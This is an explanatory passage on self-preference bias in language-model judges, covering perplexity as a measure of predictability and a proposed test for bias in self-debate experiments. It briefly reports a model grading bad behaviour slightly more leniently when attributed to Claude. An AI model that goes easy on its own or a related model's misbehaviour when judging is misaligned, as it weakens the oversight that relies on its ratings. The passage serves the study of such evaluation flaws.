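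Not every model favours itself. In *UDA* (2025), models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings on one benchmark. Naming the author can alone change a rating, but the effect is tiny in a recent model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when the prompt attributed it to Claude.

In a self-debate, a general preference of this kind cancels out because both speeches get the same bonus. It would affect the verdict only if one speech got a larger bonus.

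That could happen if the preference is really for predictable text. Wataoka and colleagues tested this idea using perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of *N* words, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word after reading everything before it,

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

with *n* = *N*. If the model gave every word a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Real models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.

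Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often models and people chose the first answer. Most of the models favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, and four of the six in the main comparison did so more strongly than people. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. The researchers conclude that models may prefer their own writing because it is familiar, whether or not they recognise it as their own.

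The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference. They found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but all of these are old. A correlation with perplexity also doesn't prove that predictability itself affects the verdict, because predictable answers may be clearer or more accurate in ways that models detect and people overlook.

If a judge favours familiar wording, one side of a self-debate could benefit even though the same model wrote both speeches. The debater knew which side it had to defend, so each speech was natural for the model in that context. A separate judge may see only the question and the speeches, so it will find a speech more predictable if it resembles what the judge would have said. The side the judge already leans towards would then gain a second advantage, and an experimenter could mistake a preference for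 familiar wording for a stronger conviction.

No published study appears to have tested this with opposing speeches by one model. The crossed table of writers and judges allows a first check. If the effects of writer and judge add up, the other three cells imply that the ban will win 62 + 60 − 52 = 70% of the self-debates. If it won 76%, the extra 6 points would be an effect that appears only when the model judges its own speeches. Predictability could explain that effect, but the model might also have an unusual idea of what makes a good argument and apply it both when debating and when judging.

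A more direct test would use an open model, for which researchers can calculate the perplexity of each speech. They could reword one speech to make it less predictable while keeping every point, have people check that it is still as clear, and see whether its side wins less often. Repeating this with the other speech would show whether the judge penalises less predictable text on both sides.
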